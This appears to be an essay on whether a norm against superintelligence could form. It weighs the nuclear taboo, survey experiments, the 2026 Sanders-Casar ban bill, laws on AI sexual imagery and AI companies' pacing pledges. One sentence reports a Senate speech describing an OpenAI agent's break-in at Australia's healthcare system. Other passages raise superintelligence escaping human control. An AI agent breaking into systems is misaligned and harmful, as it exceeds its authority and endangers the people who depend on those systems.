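The public matters most when a norm is first being established. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. These organisations started without majority support and first had to persuade most women. AI campaigners have a different problem, because most Americans already say they are worried about AI but few treat the worry as a priority.

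Finnemore and Sikkink also review ideas about which norms spread best. Clear and specific rules seem to do better than vague ones, as do rules that protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially when it is easy to see how the act causes the harm. This may be why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded internationally while the campaign against alcohol, run by many of the same people, did not. Price is sceptical of such explanations, as his history of gas suggests.

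If the theory is right, a norm against superintelligence would be hard to establish. Superintelligence might kill everyone, including children, but the causal chain from a computer program to a death is long and disputed, and campaigners have no victims to photograph, unlike those who campaigned against landmines.

It also matters which states join. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm would fail to achieve its purpose without that state. The United States refused to join the landmine treaty, but the norm against landmines spread anyway. The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that norms can even spread because great powers oppose them, as the United States, Russia and China opposed the treaties on landmines and cluster bombs.

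The landmine example offers little encouragement to campaigners against superintelligence. A country can prevent some injuries by giving up landmines, whatever the great powers do, but giving up superintelligence would not make it safer if another country built the technology and lost control of it. A norm against superintelligence therefore depends on both the United States and China. It may also depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands, because their companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that print them.

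### Does a norm need public revulsion?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a norm she calls the nuclear taboo. In her book *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), she compares the bombing of Japan with the later wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf, in which the United States fought enemies that had no nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain all of the restraint in those wars, though the Soviet Union might have retaliated on behalf of an ally.

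Some of Tannenwald's best evidence comes from officials who disliked the nuclear taboo. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Dwight Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained about the taboo and wanted to get rid of it. He would have had little reason to complain if it had not limited what the government could do. Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the taboo to peace movements and governments without nuclear weapons.

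Survey experiments suggest that ordinary Americans do not hold the taboo against using nuclear weapons very deeply. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a fictional news report about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy the laboratory with either nuclear or conventional missiles. About 19% preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90% chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%. Those who still opposed the nuclear strike mostly feared that it would set a precedent for other countries, which is a practical reason rather than a refusal to weigh consequences.

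Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then tested a much bloodier choice, modelled on the one Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015, according to Stanford News (2017), a representative sample of Americans read a made-up story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran or try to end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. In the story, the march would kill 20,000 Americans (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

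Some participants read that the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others that it would kill two million. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that just over 59% of each group would have approved of the strike. But in the group told of two million deaths, almost half preferred the strike to the invasion, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*. So some people would have supported a president's decision that they would not have made themselves.

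In another version, the United States could end the war by diplomacy if it let Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, remain as a spiritual leader. More than 40% were still willing to kill 100,000 Iranians instead, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. The researchers took this as a sign that people were not simply comparing the value of American and Iranian lives.

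These answers came from people reading an invented story, with no allies protesting and no opponents of the strike arguing on television. In a real war, some of them might have changed their minds. But a visceral taboo should stop people without any argument, so the experiments are good evidence that most Americans don't have one against nuclear weapons. CISAC's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes the researchers' conclusion that public opinion is unlikely to seriously restrain a president who is considering nuclear weapons in wartime.

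Yet no president since Truman has used nuclear weapons. The norm may be stronger among officials, officers and diplomats than among the public, or leaders may mainly have feared retaliation and the precedent they would set. On either explanation, restraint can last for eight decades without widespread public revulsion. This is the best answer to the sceptic's claim that a norm against dangerous AI would need disgust, but it also means that the restraint depends heavily on who is in office.

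The comparison has another weakness. Nuclear restraint is about using the weapons, which nine countries still own, while the danger from superintelligence might begin when someone builds it. A closer model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and inspectors check that they comply. The treaty has slowed the spread of the weapons, but it did not stop India, Pakistan or North Korea from getting them. A few failures in half a century would be a respectable record for most treaties, but might be disastrous for one on superintelligence if a single failure is enough to endanger everybody.

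### Banning superintelligence but keeping chatbots

Many campaigners try to avoid a fight with AI's users by asking to ban only systems that do not exist yet. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Browne signed in October 2025, says that AI tools may bring great benefits. This helped it attract people who agree on little else, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

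In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, tries to define the line more exactly. He argues that the danger comes from combining three qualities in one system: high intelligence, generality (competence at many kinds of task) and autonomy (the ability to act without supervision). A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very capable but narrow, so he would allow it. He wants governments to enforce the line partly by limiting computing power, with a cap of 10²⁷ operations on training any one system.

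Sanders and Casar turned the idea into a bill, which they announced on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced three weeks later. They seem to have narrowed the definition in between. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might have covered chatbots already on sale. By 23 September, they were describing superintelligence in a press release as AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*).

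According to the press release, companies that break the ban would also face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare the prison sentences to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also want the United States to seek international agreements so that nobody builds superintelligence.

Besides this permanent ban, the bill contains a temporary pause that does affect chatbots. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. The pause would stop companies from training or modifying such systems, or releasing new ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written safety rules.

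The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the model Barnett used as his example in 2023, took about twice that much computing to train. Under the bill, people could apparently keep using the chatbots they already had, but companies could not improve the larger ones for a time, so users would have to go without the upgrades they expect.

The bill's prospects improved slightly in November but remain poor. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. After the Democrats won both houses, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona congresswoman and one of the bill's original supporters, said that the pause and the ban should top the party's agenda from the first day. But both versions were still in committee, and bills that haven't passed expire when the old Congress ends.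 Sanders intends to revive his in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

His bill is still unlikely to pass in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' Senate majority at 56 to 44. Most bills need 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto this one. Democrats also disagree about what to do. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts congresswoman, is rewriting a bill that would require AI companies to report safety incidents and undergo audits but would not prohibit superintelligence.

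### Would users accept a limit on better models?

Barnett's argument can be adapted to this narrower target. Users want each new model to be better than the last, even though they do not want superintelligence itself. A series of popular improvements could therefore lead to superintelligence without any one step that people would think to ban. Nobody would feel disgust along the way, because a future system is abstract until it arrives, and by then it may be another product that people like.

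The point about abstraction is weaker than it looks. Human cloning was also hypothetical in 1997, and most Americans condemned it within a day of hearing about Dolly. But a cloned child is easier to picture than a mind that surpasses ours at everything. The nuclear case suggests that people can also take precautions against something without finding it disgusting.

Demand for better models is a more serious obstacle, but a ban that left current chatbots alone would take much less from users than Prohibition took from drinkers. Many users value even their current chatbots at only a few dollars a month, so they are unlikely to fight for an improvement they have not tried. Most of the resistance would come from heavy users, AI companies and their investors.

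Aguirre's proposed ban would also let companies keep improving products such as medical software and translation tools, as long as those products did not combine all three dangerous qualities. But many of the products companies most want to sell are agents, which are useful because they are competent at many tasks and can work unsupervised. The more popular agents become, the harder it will be to defend a ban on systems that are only slightly more advanced.

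The remaining problem is where to draw the line. An embryo is either in a womb or not, whereas AI improves by degrees and at different rates in different fields. TechRadar notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across a broad enough range of abilities had become unacceptable. A limit on computing power is easier to check, but it measures the computing used to train a system rather than how dangerous the system is, and better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. The Standard reports that the House bill would have officials adjust its threshold every year. That helps with this problem, but it is hard for people to feel strongly about a ban when what it forbids keeps changing.

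### What happened with AI-made sexual images

AI-generated sexual images do disgust people, and governments have moved against them quickly and with little opposition. Anyone with a suitable program can turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a realistic picture of her naked, or produce sexual images of children. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives voted by 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made by AI. Trump, who resists most regulation of AI, signed it the next month.

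Other governments have targeted the tools as well as the images. In 2025 the British government introduced a bill to make it a crime to possess an AI tool designed to produce sexual images of children. From 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems for making sexual images of children or intimate images of real people without their consent. Like the Act's other prohibitions, this one covers selling such a system as well as using it.

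This reaction comes closer to a visceral taboo than any other response to AI. Hardly any politician would propose legalising such images or weighs their makers' pleasure against the harm. The reaction also fits what Finnemore and Sikkink report about norms that spread easily, because the victims are identifiable women and children and anyone can see how the act harms them. Legislators could also extend existing laws, since sexual images of children were illegal long before computers could generate them.

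The disgust has not spread to AI image generators in general. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to undress women in photographs, but both soon let it return with new safeguards. Miller hoped that disgust at sexual uses would help to discredit the whole field, but so far it has not.

On the other hand, these laws show that governments can forbid one part of a popular technology while leaving the rest alone. But they work mainly by punishing people after the harm is done. A court can convict someone for making a fake picture, and the conviction may deter others. If superintelligence escaped human control, there might be no opportunity to punish anyone, so a ban would have to stop people when they had only trained a computer program that had not hurt anybody.

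### What could turn worry into a norm?

A visible disaster is the most obvious way public worry could lead to a norm. Dunant's campaign began with a battle, and the horror of the trenches strengthened a rule against gas that governments had ignored. The commenter who argued with Barnett in 2023 compared asking for a pause on AI to asking for a global lockdown in December 2019, before large numbers of people had died. He pointed out that the first real AI catastrophe might also be the last, and he hoped that regulation would not have to wait for one.

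The incidents of 2026 were serious but have not had this effect. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports a Senate speech on 2 December in which Sanders listed disruptions to air travel and banking, an outage of a classified communications system, and an OpenAI agent's break-in at Australia's healthcare system. He presented these as warnings, but they provide little basis for a norm because the companies apologised or engineers repaired the systems, and few people could name a victim. An accident that killed hundreds would be different, though people might blame the company or criminal involved and ask for better safeguards, as they usually do after a plane crash.

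Job losses could produce a large movement more quickly, because people notice when they lose their income. Finnemore and Sikkink's account suggests that a new norm depends most on this kind of domestic pressure. But this movement would probably have a different target. Someone who loses her job to a chatbot would object to the chatbot, which the campaign against superintelligence promises to leave alone. A government could satisfy her with a tax on automation or a new job, and neither would slow down the companies trying to build superintelligence. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the votes against data centres, which Sanders cited in his speech, had a similar limitation.

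Condemnation by insiders fits the ban better, because insiders worry mostly about the systems it would cover. Common Dreams reports that after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Several employees of the leading companies endorsed Sanders's bill when he introduced it. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

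Finnemore and Sikkink observe that professions are good at teaching norms to their members, as medicine teaches doctors to value life. For example, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine decided that doctors could not ethically offer cloning, which made the people who could have done the work unwilling to do it. AI researchers have taken no comparable position. Some who want a ban still work for companies racing to build what they want banned. They may have good reasons, such as making the systems safer, but outsiders could fairly wonder how wrong the work can be.

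The heads of the companies are asking for something milder than a ban. In July 2026 an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* urged slower development, and in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) writes that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He thinks refusing to build it would deprive people of these benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

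According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei proposes letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, agreeing on common standards among companies in democracies, and seeking agreements with China. He also suggests checkpoints at which a company would have to show that a model was safe before developing it further.

On 30 November he announced some first steps. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. For 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier, the company would not use that model to improve later ones. On the same day, the leaders of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems could exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required at each successive threshold.

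The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei to a man driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says that after seeing the details he should have written 85 rather than 50. If superintelligence is as dangerous as he believes, this criticism is fair, because two weeks is very little time to discover that a model is unsafe. The sceptic can also point out that a company that delays a product by six weeks still intends to make it.

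Even so, the announcements suggest that a modest norm is forming. Finnemore and Sikkink say that one can recognise a norm by how people justify themselves. The United States explained why it needed landmines in Korea, which it would not have done if nobody had objected to them. AI companies now feel obliged to explain how they will avoid going too fast. In doing so, they acknowledge a norm that nobody should build more powerful systems faster than they can make them safe. This norm is close to the safety rules that most Americans support. It does not require disgust, and it resembles the norm against defying regulators that AI Impacts found around nuclear power.

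Companies have a selfish reason to welcome such a norm if it also binds their competitors. OpenAI said that its pause in September hurt its competitive position, and it wants common standards so that careful companies do not lose out to faster ones. Companies in this position are much like the students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok together. Their self-interest is a reason to take their calls for a norm seriously, but also to doubt that they will slow down much on their own.

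### Rivalry, government and habit

Countries, like companies, can lose ground to rivals if they hold back alone. TechRadar raises the usual objection to the Sanders bill, that a ban only in the United States might just help foreign competitors. Sanders and Casar answer that the United States should seek a worldwide agreement. They are right in principle, since countries that distrusted each other did agree to limit nuclear and chemical weapons. But they often did so when they had large stocks and could count or inspect one another's weapons, and they limited chemical weapons after the strongest armies had lost interest in them. The American and Chinese governments, by contrast, still expect great advantages from AI.

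Republicans and Democrats in Congress agree more easily on competing with China than on restraining AI. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan effort to put new limits on chip exports into the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. These limits might slow China's progress, but they would not persuade either government that building superintelligence is wrong, and a Chinese official could reasonably see them as an attempt to win the AI race.

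President Trump opposes the campaigners. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the United Nations in September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Standard adds that one of his executive orders rules out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a new model. Assad denied using gas, but Trump felt no need to deny or excuse anything, which is good evidence that no norm against building superintelligence exists between states yet. Campaigners might turn his opposition to their advantage, as Petrova thinks the campaigners against landmines did with the great powers' opposition, but they would still eventually need the United States to join.

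Trump may also have made it harder for campaigners to name their target. In the same speech, he ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. The strategy of splitting the target depends on voters distinguishing superintelligence from existing chatbots. If the new term catches on, a voter who hears about a ban on superintelligence may think that Sanders wants to ban her chatbot.

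Habit could also erode public worry, though more slowly. The public came to accept IVF once it had seen healthy babies, and people may come to accept each new AI system after the previous one has done them no harm. Experience with chatbots has not reassured young adults so far. But if superintelligence arrived as the next version of a familiar product, people would have less to react to than they did with Dolly the sheep. People also tend to stop listening to warnings that have not come true for several years. Campaigners for a norm therefore have a reason to hurry that campaigners for women's suffrage, who needed 80 years, did not have.
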